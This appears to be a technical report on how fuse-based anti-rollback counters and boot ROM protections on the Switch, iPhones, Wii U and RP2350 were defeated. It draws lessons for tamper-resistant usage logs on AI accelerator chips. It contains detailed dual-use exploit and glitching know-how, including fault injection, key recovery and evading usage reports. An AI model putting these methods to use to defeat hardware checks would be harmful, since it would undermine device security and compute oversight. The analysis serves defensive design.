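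The game-card slot had a separate barrier to downgrading. According to switch.hacks.guide, a console that has started a game card on version 9.0.0 or later can't start one on any version below 9.0.0. A similar limit applies at version 4.1. Owners who wanted to be able to downgrade and still use game cards had to disable the slot while the newer version was installed. The boot ROM exploit did not remove this restriction, which shows that control of the main processor does not automatically undo a one-way change elsewhere in the device.

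The exploit also left nothing behind in the processor, so owners had to connect a computer, phone or small USB device each time they turned on the console after it had been fully off. iPhone users call such an exploit tethered. fail0verflow noted that owners could use it to revive almost any dead Tegra device, except one with damaged hardware or an irreversible change such as a burned fuse.

### Updating without burning fuses

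Owners could go further and keep the count from rising. Nintendo's first bootloader does the burning, and custom loaders start the system in its place. An owner could therefore install a new version, start it only through a custom loader, and leave the fuses as they were. Take a console with version 10.0.0 and 13 burned fuses, whose owner installs version 21.0.0:

| How the owner starts version 21.0.0 | Burned fuses afterwards | Can version 10.0.0 later start normally? |
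|---|---|---|
| Only through a custom loader | 13 | Yes |
| Once through Nintendo's bootloader, by accident | 22 | No, only with the exploit |

A single normal start was enough to burn all nine fuses. Owners guarded against this with a setting called AutoRCM, which corrupts the console's start-up data so that it always goes into recovery mode. According to switch.hacks.guide, the console then can't start without the exploit, charges slowly in recovery mode, and, if the battery runs flat, must recharge to at least 10% before the custom system will start.

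Removing a resistor on the Xbox 360 and blocking increments on AMD laptops made attempts to raise the counter fail. Burn avoidance on the Switch instead keeps the program that raises the counter from running, so its check for a successful burn never runs either. An accelerator would have the same weakness if its log counter depended on start-up software to raise it. Reading the counter back after each increment protects against a blocked signal, but not against an owner who has replaced the software that sends it.

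Custom firmware has kept up with Nintendo's Switch updates for years. Atmosphere-NX's *Atmosphère 1.11.1*, the ninety-first release of the most widely used custom firmware, added support for Nintendo's firmware version 22.1.0 in 2026.

### The console's own record of use

The Switch also keeps a kind of usage log, recording what its owner does and reporting it to Nintendo, which can ban a console from online play. ReSwitched described these reports as extremely detailed. They include crashes with their error codes, and home-made programs often produce codes that Nintendo's own software does not. The guide at switch.hacks.guide warns that a console used offline still reports that activity when it reconnects.

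This arrangement has much in common with the proposed logs for AI chips, including a remote inspector and a penalty. It caught careless owners, and the bans listed on switch.hacks.guide followed conspicuous acts such as playing pirated games online, cheating, or installing home-made programs in a format that could show up in Nintendo's reports.

More careful owners kept two systems. Atmosphère can run a complete copy of the Switch's software from a memory card, leaving the original in the console's internal storage untouched. Owners experiment on the copy, which they keep offline, and use the original for online play. According to the guide, this removes the risk of a ban. fail0verflow had similarly concluded that software on the console could not detect the exploit if the owner left the internal storage alone.

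The hidden sessions ran on the same processor but wrote their records elsewhere, so nobody had to rewind the original system's log. That log is authentic and complete for the sessions run on that system, and a counter attached to it would match. A log counter can expose a restored copy, but to expose a second system, the hardware would have to count work regardless of which software was running.

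### checkm8: iPhones from 2011 to 2017

On 27 September 2019, a hacker called axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for the boot ROM in Apple's A5 to A11 chips, which covers the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X. According to The Hacker News (2019), the exploit works only over USB, so the attacker needs physical access to the phone, and it is a starting point for a jailbreak tool rather than a full jailbreak.

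Axi0mX found the boot ROM flaw by studying Apple's 2018 fix for a use-after-free error in the USB code of the bootloader iBoot. In such an error, a program keeps using memory after releasing it, and an attacker can fill that memory with other data in the meantime. Apple could update iBoot on phones it had already sold, but it could not update the boot ROM. Makers often reuse code between the boot ROM and later programs, so a public fix to a later program can reveal a permanent flaw in the boot ROM.

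Trail of Bits noted that the A12 and A13 chips were safe and that Apple was still selling the vulnerable iPhone 8. It advised journalists, activists and politicians to move to a newer phone.

Control of the boot ROM gave owners a way around Apple's signature check. The exploit lets a connected computer read and write the phone's memory and run functions of its choice. Elcomsoft's *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (2026), by a company that makes tools for extracting data from phones, explains one method of starting unsigned software from there:

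1. Copy the relevant part of the boot ROM into ordinary memory.
2. Change the copy so that it skips the signature check.
3. Change the tables that translate memory addresses, so that the processor runs the copy instead of the original.

The code in the silicon stays the same, but the phone doesn't use that part of it again until the next restart. Until then, the phone accepts a modified system through the same tools that install Apple's own releases.

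Owners also used checkm8 to downgrade. iDownloadBlog's *Semaphorin checkm8-based tethered downgrade and jailbreak tool gets support for A10X* reports on a program that installs older iOS versions on some of these devices without a saved approval from Apple's server. The nonce in an approval and the security epoch can block a downgrade only if the phone checks them. As on the Switch, the downgrade is tethered, so the phone needs a computer each time it starts the old version.

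On the iPhone 4S, 5 and 5c, which have no Secure Enclave, checkm8 also let an attacker ignore the count of wrong passcodes, as an earlier boot ROM exploit had in 2013.

### usbliter8: the iPhone XS to the iPhone 11

The A12 and A13 had no public working boot ROM exploit until 18 June 2026, when the research group Paradigm Shift published one, according to *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices* (Paganini, 2026). *Unpatchable BootROM Exploit 'usbliter8' Released for iPhone XS Through iPhone 11* (iClarified, 2026) calls it the first publicly documented flaw of this kind since checkm8. It affects the iPhone XS, XS Max and XR, the iPhone 11 models, the second iPhone SE, several iPads, and the S4 and S5 chips in Apple Watches. 9to5Mac reports that Paradigm Shift shared its findings with Apple and coordinated the release with the company.

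The Switch flaw was a mistake in the boot ROM's code. usbliter8 instead starts with a hardware bug in the USB controller, the circuit that receives incoming data and writes it to memory. Paradigm Shift combined this bug with a mistake in how Apple's firmware configured the device.

A USB control request starts with a packet of fixed size. Its fields for direction, type, recipient, request, value, index and length add up to:

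1 + 2 + 5 + 8 + 16 + 16 + 16 = 64 bits, or 8 bytes

The exploit sends packets that are too short, which makes a pointer in the controller underflow, moving it back past the start of its memory area. Data from the cable can then end up in memory that the boot ROM uses for other purposes. The Switch exploit instead used a response that was too long and ran past the end of a buffer. With both exploits, an attacker can redirect the boot ROM before it has verified any software.

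An ordinary computer can't carry out the attack because its USB hardware won't send such malformed packets. Paradigm Shift instead used a microcontroller board that produces the electrical signals directly. Its chip is the RP2350, the one from Raspberry Pi's hacking contest. Paradigm Shift's *usbliter8* gives the exploit's run time as 0.7 to 1.2 seconds. The exploit depends on precise timing, and the group warns that even unrelated changes to its code can make it less reliable.

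The A13 has been harder to attack than the A12. An older microcontroller, the RP2040, can be used to attack the A12, though not reliably, but it doesn't work on the A13 at all. The tools for the A12 are also more advanced. When first published, usbliter8 could only turn on a debugging port, which requires special equipment, and start a bootloader that the user had already unpacked and, if necessary, decrypted. These limits applied to both chips.

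On 15 July 2026 Elcomsoft published a modified version for the A12 that restored most of what checkm8 had offered. The company added an entry to the phone's address tables during the exploit so that it could change those tables afterwards, then switched off the signature check the same way as on older phones.

| | limera1n (2010) | checkm8 (2019) | usbliter8 as published | usbliter8 as modified by Elcomsoft |
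|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Before the A5 | A5 to A11 | A12, A13, S4, S5 | A12 |
| Runs from an ordinary computer | Yes | Yes, except on the A5 | No | No |
| Reads and writes memory | Yes | Yes | Only through the debugging port | Yes |
| Starts unsigned system images | Yes | After a change to the signature check | No, only an unpacked bootloader | After a change to the signature check |

Elcomsoft said that its version was incompatible with the original, and that it had published early hoping other developers would adopt a single standard. The company also planned to build the exploit into its forensic software. Within a month of the disclosure, the A12 exploit had gone from a demonstration to something a commercial product could use. There were still no equivalent tools for the A13.

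### What the Secure Enclave still protects

Neither Paradigm Shift nor Elcomsoft demonstrated an attack on the Secure Enclave. This matters most for the passcode, because even if an attacker replaces iOS with software that ignores the limit on guesses, each guess still has to pass through the Secure Enclave and its storage chip. The eighth-generation iPad, released in autumn 2020 with an A12, also has counter lockboxes.

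The Secure Enclave probably limits downgrades too, because it still needs separate approval from Apple. Elcomsoft showed that an A12 phone can start an unsigned system, but not that it can run any earlier version with all its functions.

These phones therefore have two kinds of protected number, which usbliter8 affects differently. The main processor's start-up code checks the security epoch, so an attacker who controls that code can skip the check. A separate processor enforces the passcode count and continues to do so after the main processor is compromised. A log counter would also be better placed on a separate processor, although that processor can count only the work it can observe. If the accelerator's main firmware reports each job to it, an attacker who controls that firmware can leave jobs out.

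### Why better fuses would not have helped

The fuses remained intact in all three cases. On the Switch, the fuse count stayed the same and still blocked old versions whenever the owner started the console normally. Paradigm Shift's sample status line for an exploited A12 still shows a value of 1 in the SCEP field, which is presumably the security epoch. More fuses, or fuses that are harder to alter, would have made no difference to any of these attacks.

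Checking the fuses earlier would not have helped much either. If the Switch's boot ROM had compared them itself before starting the first bootloader, an attacker in recovery mode would still have taken over before the comparison. Recovery mode has to work when all the device's other software is broken, so it has to be in the boot ROM, and it has to accept outside data before it can verify them. USB is a complicated protocol to implement there, and some of its requests arrive before the device has received anything it could check a signature on. The flaw in Qualcomm's emergency download mode, published in 2026, was also in boot ROM recovery code.

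The makers' best defence was new hardware. The table shows how long each device had been on sale when a boot ROM exploit for it became public.

| Device | On sale from | Exploit published | Time in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | 1.1 years |
| iPhone 4S (A5) | October 2011 | September 2019 | 8.0 years |
| iPhone 8 (A11) | September 2017 | September 2019 | 2.0 years |
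| iPhone XS (A12) | September 2018 | June 2026 | 7.7 years |
| iPhone 11 (A13) | September 2019 | June 2026 | 6.7 years |

The times vary widely because one flaw can affect many generations of a chip. The A5 and A11 were broken on the same day, although the A11 was six years newer. The dates are also later than the first discovery of the flaws. ReSwitched and fail0verflow both had working exploits before the leak of April 2018, and someone who wanted to hide a chip's past use would have no reason to publish. A log counter is therefore at risk from the day someone first finds a flaw in the boot ROM, and the maker may not learn of it until years later.

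## 2018 to 2026: repaired Switch consoles, glitching modchips and the Switch 2

From about the middle of 2018, Nintendo sold Switch consoles on which the USB exploit no longer worked. These had the same processor and boot ROM as before, but Nintendo and NVIDIA had blocked the exploit by burning different fuses at the factory. From 2020, owners could buy modchips that broke into these consoles by glitching the boot ROM's check of the next program. The Switch 2, released in June 2025, reportedly has extra protection against glitching. Its first public jailbreak, in October 2026, relied on software flaws instead of glitching.

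### How fuses corrected the boot ROM

Each time the Switch starts, its boot ROM copies its own patches from the fuses into a small circuit. When the boot processor fetches an instruction from a patched address, this circuit supplies a replacement instruction.

Switchbrew distinguishes two batches of repaired consoles, which differ from the original and from the later Mariko model as follows:

| Console | USB in recovery mode |
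|---|---|
| Original | A computer can request up to 65,535 bytes |
| Repaired, first batch | A fuse selects the processor's other USB controller |
| Repaired, second batch | A patch in the fuses caps each request at 255 bytes |
| Mariko, from 2019 | A revised chip without the flaw always uses the other controller |

The fix in the first batch presumably worked because the boot ROM has separate code for the other controller, without the error. The patch in the second batch changes a single instruction so that the boot ROM clears the upper 8 bits of the 16-bit length field. The largest possible request then shrinks like this:

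- Before: 11111111 11111111 = 65,535 bytes
- After: 00000000 11111111 = 255 bytes

The exploit had to copy many kilobytes to reach the stack, so a 255-byte copy is harmless. The fix replaced one of the twelve existing patches, the one that had dealt with a delay in the other USB controller.

According to Switchbrew's *Switch System Flaws*, the production fuse blocks the burning of all other fuses except those reserved for the device maker. The anti-downgrade count uses reserved fuses, so Nintendo can still raise it on a console in a customer's home. The patches don't use reserved fuses, so this patch couldn't be added to consoles already sold. The count, the patches and the production fuse are all in the same fuse memory.

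Buyers couldn't easily tell the versions apart. The website jonlu.ca reprinted advice that a console bought after about August 2018 was probably repaired, that the serial number gave a hint, and that the only sure test was to try the exploit.

Old firmware was valuable again on repaired consoles. Before version 8.0.0, an attacker who already controlled the core of the operating system could take over the boot processor as the console went to sleep, then exploit a different boot ROM flaw when it woke up. Nintendo closed this route in 8.0.0 but did not burn another fuse until 8.1.0, so the fuses blocked a return to 7.0.0 from 8.1.0 but not from 8.0.1. This may be why jonlu.ca expected many repaired consoles to become hackable if they stayed on version 8.0.1 or below.

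### What the Mariko chip fixed

In 2019 Nintendo switched to a revised processor, codenamed Mariko. Switchbrew lists nine hardware flaws in the original Switch. Mariko fixed four of them, including the USB flaw and one that attackers could use when the console woke from sleep. Four others have no listed fix, and the status of the ninth is unknown.

One of the flaws without a listed fix affects keys that software can use but not read. The processor stores a 256-bit key as eight 32-bit words, and software can overwrite one word at a time. An attacker can replace the words with zeros one by one and encrypt the same test message after each step. Just before the last replacement, only one word is still unknown, so at most 2^32 guesses will find it. Working backwards through the other results recovers the remaining words. The total number of guesses is:

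8 × 2^32 = 2^35, or about 34 billion

A computer can make that many guesses, whereas guessing the whole key at once would take up to 2^256. A log counter's device key would need protection against partial overwriting as well as reading.

Mariko also has its own boot ROM patches in fuses, and several of them look like defences against glitching:

- **Filling unused memory.** The boot ROM fills it with an instruction that jumps to itself, so a processor that a glitch sends to the wrong place gets stuck there.
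- **Erasing rejected programs.** If a bootloader fails verification, the boot ROM overwrites it in the same way.
- **Longer random waits.** The boot ROM pauses for random periods as it runs, and a patch doubles their maximum length, which makes it harder to time a glitch.
- **A test value.** The boot ROM stores a fixed number before it checks a message in recovery mode. It carries on only if that number has become zero by the end of the check. If a glitch skips the check, the number stays as it was and the boot ROM halts.

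### Modchips for every model

The modchips attack the console's normal start instead of its recovery mode, so the test value does not get in their way. switch.hacks.guide's *Introduction to Modchips* says that they work on every console, including all the repaired ones. The attack goes as follows:

1. The boot ROM loads a program that the modchip has put in place of Nintendo's first bootloader.
2. While the boot ROM verifies this program, the modchip briefly lowers the processor's voltage.
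3. If the boot ROM wrongly accepts the program, it runs. If not, the modchip restarts the console and tries again.

The fuses hold a hash of Nintendo's public key. The boot ROM first checks that the key supplied with the bootloader matches this hash, then uses the key to check the bootloader's signature. An attacker can sign a program with their own key and glitch the hash comparison, or keep Nintendo's key and glitch the signature check. The guide describes the target only as the boot ROM's verification of firmware, which could mean either check.

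The fuse count does not affect this, because the modchip has replaced the bootloader that counts the fuses. The owner can then downgrade and avoid burning fuses as freely as on the original consoles. If the boot ROM had counted the fuses instead, the attacker would have had to glitch one more comparison or give their own program a high enough version number.

Random waits slow such an attack but don't stop it. Suppose longer waits cut a glitch's chance of hitting the right moment from one in 50 to one in 100. The average number of attempts then rises from 50 to 100, which adds 50 seconds at one attempt per second. MITRE's *TID-105*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, cites the Switch as a known case of glitching and notes that finding the right strength and timing usually takes many trials. A modchip's developer does that work once, and every buyer benefits.

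These modchips also became cheaper. Team Xecuter sold the first ones commercially, and by 2023 hobbyists had a version that ran on the RP2040, a Raspberry Pi microcontroller that costs about a dollar.

### Prosecution and bans

Team Xecuter was a business. Temkin, who disclosed the USB flaw, objected to the group's open support for piracy and to its profiting from secret knowledge, according to Packet Storm's *The Unpatchable Exploit That Makes Every Current Nintendo Switch Hackable*. In October 2020 US prosecutors announced charges against three of its members. One of them, Gary Bowser, pleaded guilty and received a 40-month prison sentence in February 2022. He agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million in restitution and another $10 million to settle a civil suit.

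A prosecution like this can deter people who sell attacks to the public, but it would have less effect on the owner of an AI accelerator who secretly develops an attack for their own use.

Nintendo's other non-technical defence is to ban modified consoles from its online service, mostly on the evidence of the activity reports that they send. A ban works only if Nintendo can recognise the console, so each Switch identifies itself with its own certificate and a matching private key. Only the processor's secure mode can use that key. Other software sends it a message m and a second number N, called the modulus, and gets back:

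m^d mod N

Here d is the secret part of the key, and "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. Switchbrew found that the secure mode did not check whether N was the right modulus, so an attacker could choose one that revealed d. In a toy example, the attacker sends m = 3 and N = 17 and receives 5. 3^5 = 243 = 14 × 17 + 5, and no other exponent from 0 to 15 gives the same remainder, so d must be 5. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, but the calculation is still manageable if N is one of certain primes of that size.

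A banned console could pose as another one by using a stolen key and its certificate. An AI chip would have the same flaw if the circuit that uses its hidden key accepted unchecked inputs. Its owner could then sign a false usage log without opening the chip.

Bans also don't affect owners who stay offline. Walker (2026), in *Nintendo Shuts Down Switch 2 Jailbreak, Sending Hackers Back To Square One*, notes that Nintendo could do little about modified original consoles whose owners avoided its online services. He adds that very few owners modified their consoles, and that the company's software sales broke records anyway. A console maker can tolerate a few thousand modified machines, but an inspector of AI chips may not be able to, because a single owner with many accelerators could be the one the log was meant to detect.

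The Switch 2's new user agreement allows Nintendo to make modified consoles unusable, according to Notebookcheck's *Switch 2*. This is a stronger penalty than before.

### Two cores in step

The Switch 2 reportedly uses dual-core lockstep to defend against glitching. Two identical processor cores run the same program, and a circuit compares their results. If a glitch makes one core skip an instruction, the results differ and the chip can halt.

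To get through, a glitch has to cause the same error in both cores. Suppose it does so in one core once in 100 attempts. If the two cores failed independently, the chance for both would be:

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

At one attempt per second, the average wait would rise from under two minutes to almost three hours. The cores are unlikely to be fully independent, since a voltage drop can reach both at once. One remedy is to run the second core a few cycles behind the first, so that the glitch hits them at different instructions.

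The evidence that the Switch 2 works this way is thin. It comes from a forum commenter called Retr0id, who wrote in a discussion titled *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* that both the boot processor and a separate security processor use lockstep. Nothing in the thread shows whether the second core runs with a delay.

Lockstep doesn't protect against software bugs, because both cores would run the same faulty instructions and get the same result. The 2018 USB exploit would have worked just as well on two cores as on one.

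### The Switch 2 jailbreak of October 2026

Early attacks on the Switch 2 achieved little. Someone showed a limited exploit on the day the console went on sale. Racinowska, in *Switch 2 has been hacked on day 1*, called it a tiny crack rather than a jailbreak. That same week, jpeisach (2025) wrote in *I watched NVIDIA's security keynote* that anyone who had bought a second console to keep for a future software exploit might as well return it. In July 2026 the developer Gezine presented an exploit that worked offline on all firmware versions, but it did not escape the sandbox that separates an app from the rest of the system.

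On 22 October 2026 the security researcher Sammy Hajhamid published ns2jb, apparently the first jailbreak for the Switch 2. It worked on version 23.0.1, the newest at the time. Doolan (2026), in *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit*, reports that it let owners run homemade programs, change games and back up saved files. It started from SmileBASIC 4, a programming tool for the original Switch, which soon disappeared from Nintendo's shop in the US and Europe. Like the 2018 exploit, the jailbreak was tethered.

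Hajhamid had OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, do much of the work. TechSpot's *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreaking is here, with homebrew, modding, and reverse engineering* (2026) reports that Codex could send USB inputs to the console and see its video output, while a small motorised switch pressed the power button whenever the console crashed. Codex's first successful attack went through the console's web software but did not let home-made programs run, so Hajhamid gave it new goals. The jailbreak took about two weeks. An AI chip's owner could set up a similar search and would probably have more hardware to run it on.

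Within days, hackers extended the exploit to copy firmware and games to a PC. It still gave no access to the kernel, the core of the operating system, according to Hüber's *Nintendo Switch 2*.

Nintendo patched the vulnerability on 10 November with version 23.5.0, 19 days after the jailbreak came out. SmileBASIC and another game, *Civilization VII*, still had exploitable flaws, but an attacker could no longer use them to reach the rest of the system.

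Attacks on consoles that were already jailbroken continued after the update. By 25 November, GamesRadar+'s *The era of Switch 2 piracy is here* reported a new hack that let these consoles play copied games. Their owners had presumably not installed 23.5.0. As of December 2026, no public attack is known to reach the Switch 2's boot ROM or bypass its downgrade protection.

That protection matters more on the Switch 2 than on the original console because ns2jb, unlike the 2018 exploit, works only on system versions before 23.5.0. If the Switch 2 counts fuses as its predecessor does, and Nintendo raised the count with that update, an owner who installed it can't return to a vulnerable version without first hacking the boot process.

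## 2023 to 2025: attacks on the reading of the fuses

On the Switch, owners got around the fuse count by running their own code before or during the check. Two other attacks, on Nintendo's older Wii U console and on Raspberry Pi's RP2350 microcontroller, made the processor misread its fuses by disrupting the step that copies their values into registers at power-on. The fuses themselves stayed burned. For a fuse-based counter, this kind of attack matters most, because even a signed report to an inspector would contain the wrong count.

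### The Wii U's shortened copy

The Wii U has 1,024 bytes of fuse memory. According to WiiUBrew, a volunteer-written reference on the console, Nintendo programs these fuses at the factory, and they hold the console's encryption keys. One of the fuses locks the JTAG debugging port. This lock has to take effect before any software runs, so the processor copies all the fuses into registers immediately after a reset.

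The copying circuit handles one byte every two clock cycles and keeps a counter of the bytes it still has to copy. According to WiiUBrew's *Wii U system flaws*, a reset clears the registers but not this counter. The hacker shinyquagsire23 used the mistake in an attack called de_Fuse:

1. The console starts copying, with 1,024 bytes to go (0x400 in hexadecimal).
2. After N bytes, the attacker resets the processor. The registers return to zero, but the counter stays at 1,024 − N.
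3. The processor starts copying again and stops after 1,024 − N bytes, when the counter runs out.
4. The registers for the other N bytes still contain zeros, as if nobody had ever burned those fuses.

| Bytes copied before the second reset (N) | Bytes copied after it | Bytes left at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 0 |
| 256 | 768 | 256 |
| 768 | 256 | 768 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |

WiiUBrew reports that all the fuses read as zero if the second reset comes after 1,830 cycles, just before the last byte is copied. Copying 1,024 bytes at two cycles per byte should take 2,048 cycles, so the attackers may have counted the cycles of a different clock. Either count takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on the console's 27 MHz clock.

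When every fuse reads as zero, the debugging port is open and the processor runs a first loader that is neither signed nor encrypted. This is presumably how the processor behaves before Nintendo burns any fuses. The attack also disables the rollback check. It doesn't change the version number used for that check, which the Wii U stores in a small rewritable memory chip, but no program checks the number anymore.

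De_Fuse uses an ordinary reset at an unexpected moment, whereas the Xbox 360 glitch used a reset pulse too short to restart the processor. Because de_Fuse doesn't disturb the voltage or corrupt an instruction, a glitch detector would not detect it.

The attack is also cheap. The *de_Fuse NAND stuff guide*, written for people repairing dead consoles, lists a $4 Raspberry Pi Pico, a memory card and some soldering experience as requirements. It estimates that the job takes 10 to 20 minutes, compared with over a day using the older method. StroopwafelCFW's *wii_u_modchip*, a project for a modchip based on the flaw, dates from April 2023. WiiUBrew lists no hardware version that fixes the flaw, although clearing the counter together with the registers would have prevented it.

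### Recovering a key byte by byte

The same flaw exposed the 16-byte key that the boot ROM uses to decrypt the first loader. This was possible because, on this console, the attacker can choose how much of the key reaches the registers, the boot ROM checks the loader's signature before decrypting it, and a reset does not clear the working memory.

The signature covers the encrypted loader, so the signature check still passes if part of the key is missing. The processor then decrypts the loader with the incomplete key and leaves a garbled result in memory. The attacker resets the console again, this time with all fuses at zero, and runs a program that collects the result.

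With a delay of 176 cycles before the second reset, the whole key is zero. Shortening the delay in steps lets in one more byte at a time. For a key of only three bytes, 7A C1 05, the attacker would collect these results:

| Run | Key in the registers | What the attacker can find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00 00 00 | A starting point |
| 2 | 7A 00 00 | The first byte |
| 3 | 7A C1 00 | The second byte |

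To find the first byte, the attacker decrypts the loader on a computer, trying each of the 256 possible values until the output matches the result of run 2. The attacker finds the second byte the same way, using run 3. For the last byte, the attacker tries each value until the output is a working program.

The real key needs 16 runs and at most this many trial decryptions:

16 × 256 = 4,096

The timing attack on the Xbox 360 needed at most the same number of guesses, but each one took two seconds on the console, while a computer can test all the guesses in this attack almost instantly. Hackers had already found a way to get this key by glitching the boot ROM, which required precise timing.

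### What a shortened copy would do to a log counter

A log counter with this flaw would be worse than GigaDevice's flash counter because a shortened copy gives the same wrong number every time, while the flash counter's false values varied from one glitch to the next.

Suppose a counter uses 256 fuses in 32 bytes and has reached 100. The first twelve bytes are full (96 fuses), and the thirteenth has four burned fuses. If the copying stops before the thirteenth byte, the registers show a count of 96, or 88 if it stops a byte earlier. An owner who had saved the log at entry 96 or 88 could restore that copy, and its entry count would match the registers.

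The order of the fuses could prevent this particular attack. If the chip copied its signing key after the counter, any copy that stopped early enough to lower the count would also leave out the key, and the chip could no longer sign a valid report.

### How the RP2350's guard word failed

Raspberry Pi expected attackers to interfere with the reading of the RP2350's antifuses, so the circuit that reads the security settings also reads a known value, 0x333333, which the company calls a guard word. If the power fails during a reading, the guard word should come out wrong, and the chip can reject the settings it read at about the same time.

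Aedan Cullen, one of the four winners of the company's hacking challenge, found that this memory does not return random data when its power fails. As Raspberry Pi explains, it can repeat the last value it read while the power was good. Cullen cut the power just after a guard read, so the memory went on returning the guard word. In simplified form:

| Step | Normal power | Power cut after the first step |
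|---|---|---|
| Guard read | 333333 | 333333 |
| Security settings | The real settings | 333333 |
| Next guard read | 333333 | 333333 |

The guard reads passed because the false value matched the one they check for. Cullen could cut the power to this memory alone because it has its own supply pin. IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures* (2025) notes that the chip's glitch detectors do not monitor that supply.

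The false settings also helped the attacker. The RP2350 has two kinds of processor core, Arm and RISC-V, and a setting to disable each. Its security features protect only the Arm cores, so a secured chip disables the RISC-V ones. In binary, the digit 3 is 0011, so half the bits of the guard word are 1s. The bits that disable the Arm and RISC-V cores happened to be 1s, and the bit that disables debugging was a 0. When both kinds of core are set to be disabled, the chip disables only the Arm cores. It therefore started the unprotected RISC-V cores with debugging allowed, and Cullen could read the secret.

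In *Hacking the RP2350*, Cullen acknowledges that luck was involved. He argues that elaborate protections fail if they completely trust the simple hardware operations beneath them, and that designers should fully test new features built on older circuits.

He did not try to change the chip's version count. On a 24-fuse counter, the guard word would look like 12 burned fuses, whatever the true number. Such counters use a thermometer code, in which all the 1s come before the 0s. A circuit that checked for this order would reject the guard word's 0011 0011 pattern, but one that only added up the 1s would accept a count of 12.

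### The four other attacks

*USENIX WOOT’25 Artifact Appendix* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) lists the equipment for all five attacks on the RP2350. The table covers all of them except Cullen's.

| Attack | Result | Equipment | Cost or effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage glitch during a USB restart command | The chip runs unsigned code | Voltage-glitching tool | A project of several months |
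| Laser pulse during start-up | The chip verifies one program and runs another | Laser rig and a chip with its package ground open | About $500 to $150,000 for a rig |
| Two electromagnetic pulses | The chip fails to lock a page of antifuses, which the attacker then reads over USB | Coil and pulse generator | No published figure |
| Ion-beam imaging | The attacker reads the antifuses from the bare silicon | Focused ion beam microscope | About $200 an hour to rent |

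Tom's Hardware's *Hackers hope to democratize laser-based processor hacking* reports that the best commercial laser equipment costs up to $150,000 and a basic but effective set about $10,000. Two hackers planned to release a design that costs around $500 to build. Hackaday's *All the Attacks on the RP2350* (2025) reports that Kévin Courdesses, who won with the laser attack, built his own rig on a 3D-printable microscope stage. His laser pulse stopped the processor from loading a new address, so it verified the data at an old address, where he had put a genuine program. Keysight counts his rig as another example of low-cost laser equipment.

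The electromagnetic attack, by the security team Hextree, had to corrupt two instructions during a single boot. Slides by Muench and colleagues show that the attack moved the bits that lock a page of antifuses from one end of a 32-bit word to the other, where the locking circuit ignores them.

### Photographing the antifuses

The ion-beam attack requires the most expensive equipment, but it doesn't depend on any mistake in the RP2350's start-up. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (*RP2350 Hacking Challenge*, 2025) removed the chip's package and wiring down to the contacts of the antifuse cells, then scanned the cells with a weak beam of positive ions. The beam's charge drains away at programmed cells but not at unprogrammed ones, so the contacts of programmed cells look bright and the others look dark.

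Two cells share each contact, so the image shows only whether at least one of them is programmed. This is often enough to read a key, because the neighbouring cells may be blank. A chip's user can hide a key by storing its opposite in those cells. For example, the key 1011 would be stored next to 0100, and every contact would look bright. The team expected that an attacker could defeat this by using the ion beam to disconnect one cell of each pair, but had not tried it.

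A microscope of this kind costs several hundred thousand dollars. The team cites a university that charges $200 an hour for the machine and $165 for an operator. It estimates one to two weeks of preparation on test chips, then one to two days per target. If all of that second phase were machine time, two eight-hour days with an operator would cost:

16 × ($200 + $165) = $5,840

The team calls the risk of ruining a chip small, while Raspberry Pi calls it moderate. Either way, an attacker would want spare chips. An RP2350 costs about a dollar and an accelerator far more, but an owner with thousands of accelerators could sacrifice a few to extract a shared key.

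Synopsys, which designed this antifuse memory, advertised its contents as virtually impossible to detect by physical attack. IOActive's *Novel Invasive Attack on One-Time-Programmable Antifuse Memory* (2025) considers the whole product family vulnerable when made on the same 40-nanometre manufacturing process. IOActive had not tested other processes or other vendors' designs, but it expected the method to work widely. Zonenberg and colleagues advise chip designers to use a circuit outside the memory to encrypt what they store in fuses, so that an attacker would have to reverse-engineer that circuit too. Protective wiring above the memory does not help, because the attack involves removing it.

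Imaging can't lower a count, so it threatens a log counter only through the device key.

### How well the glitch detectors worked

IOActive measured how often it could disturb a simple test program with voltage glitches that the RP2350's detectors missed. The detectors have four sensitivity levels and are off by default.

| Sensitivity | Best success rate without detection |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost 14% |
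| 1 | About the same as level 0 |
| 2 | Almost 7% |
| 3 | About 1 in 625,000 |

The equipment made about 30 attempts per second, so even at the highest setting one success took an average of:

625,000 / 30 ≈ 20,800 seconds, or 5.8 hours

The test conditions favoured the attacker because the program ran the vulnerable instruction every few clock cycles and signalled when to glitch. IOActive thought a real attack of this type might take several months.

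Marius Muench's voltage attack exploited the detectors' tuning for a 150 MHz clock. The boot ROM's USB program ran from a slower clock, at which the detectors worked less well. The electromagnetic attack avoided the detectors because they measure only at certain places on the chip, and a small coil can disturb an area between those places.

After the challenge, Raspberry Pi also concluded that it had overestimated how hard it is to cause several faults in one start. Hextree caused its double fault fairly reliably, which matters for any chip that relies on repeated checks.

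The chip can also insert a random pause of 0 to 127 cycles before certain security instructions, but Hextree found that an attacker could measure the pauses from outside the chip. Raspberry Pi now advises against using them because in practice they can make an attack easier to time.

### The repaired chip, and others who repeated the attack

In July 2025 Raspberry Pi released a repaired version of the chip, called A4. The company's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* says a new boot ROM fixes the flaws behind the voltage, laser and electromagnetic attacks. To stop Cullen's attack, the company changed the circuitry around the antifuse memory, which required altering only the chip's wiring layers. The antifuses are the same, so ion-beam imaging still works.

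Raspberry Pi withdrew its remaining stock of A2, the first version of the RP2350. It had already sold more than half a million boards in the chip's first year, and it can't repair the antifuse-reading circuit in those boards.

Cullen's attack on the old version won $20,000 in January 2025, and other people soon repeated it. In *Glitching the Raspberry Pico with a Raspberry Pico*, mkesenheimer used a home-made tool and succeeded in 2.5% of attempts, or one in 40. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2025, the organisers of the challenge gave out a practice board with separate access to the antifuse supply. Hextree's *The RP2350 Hacking Challenge* says this makes it possible to recreate the glitch.

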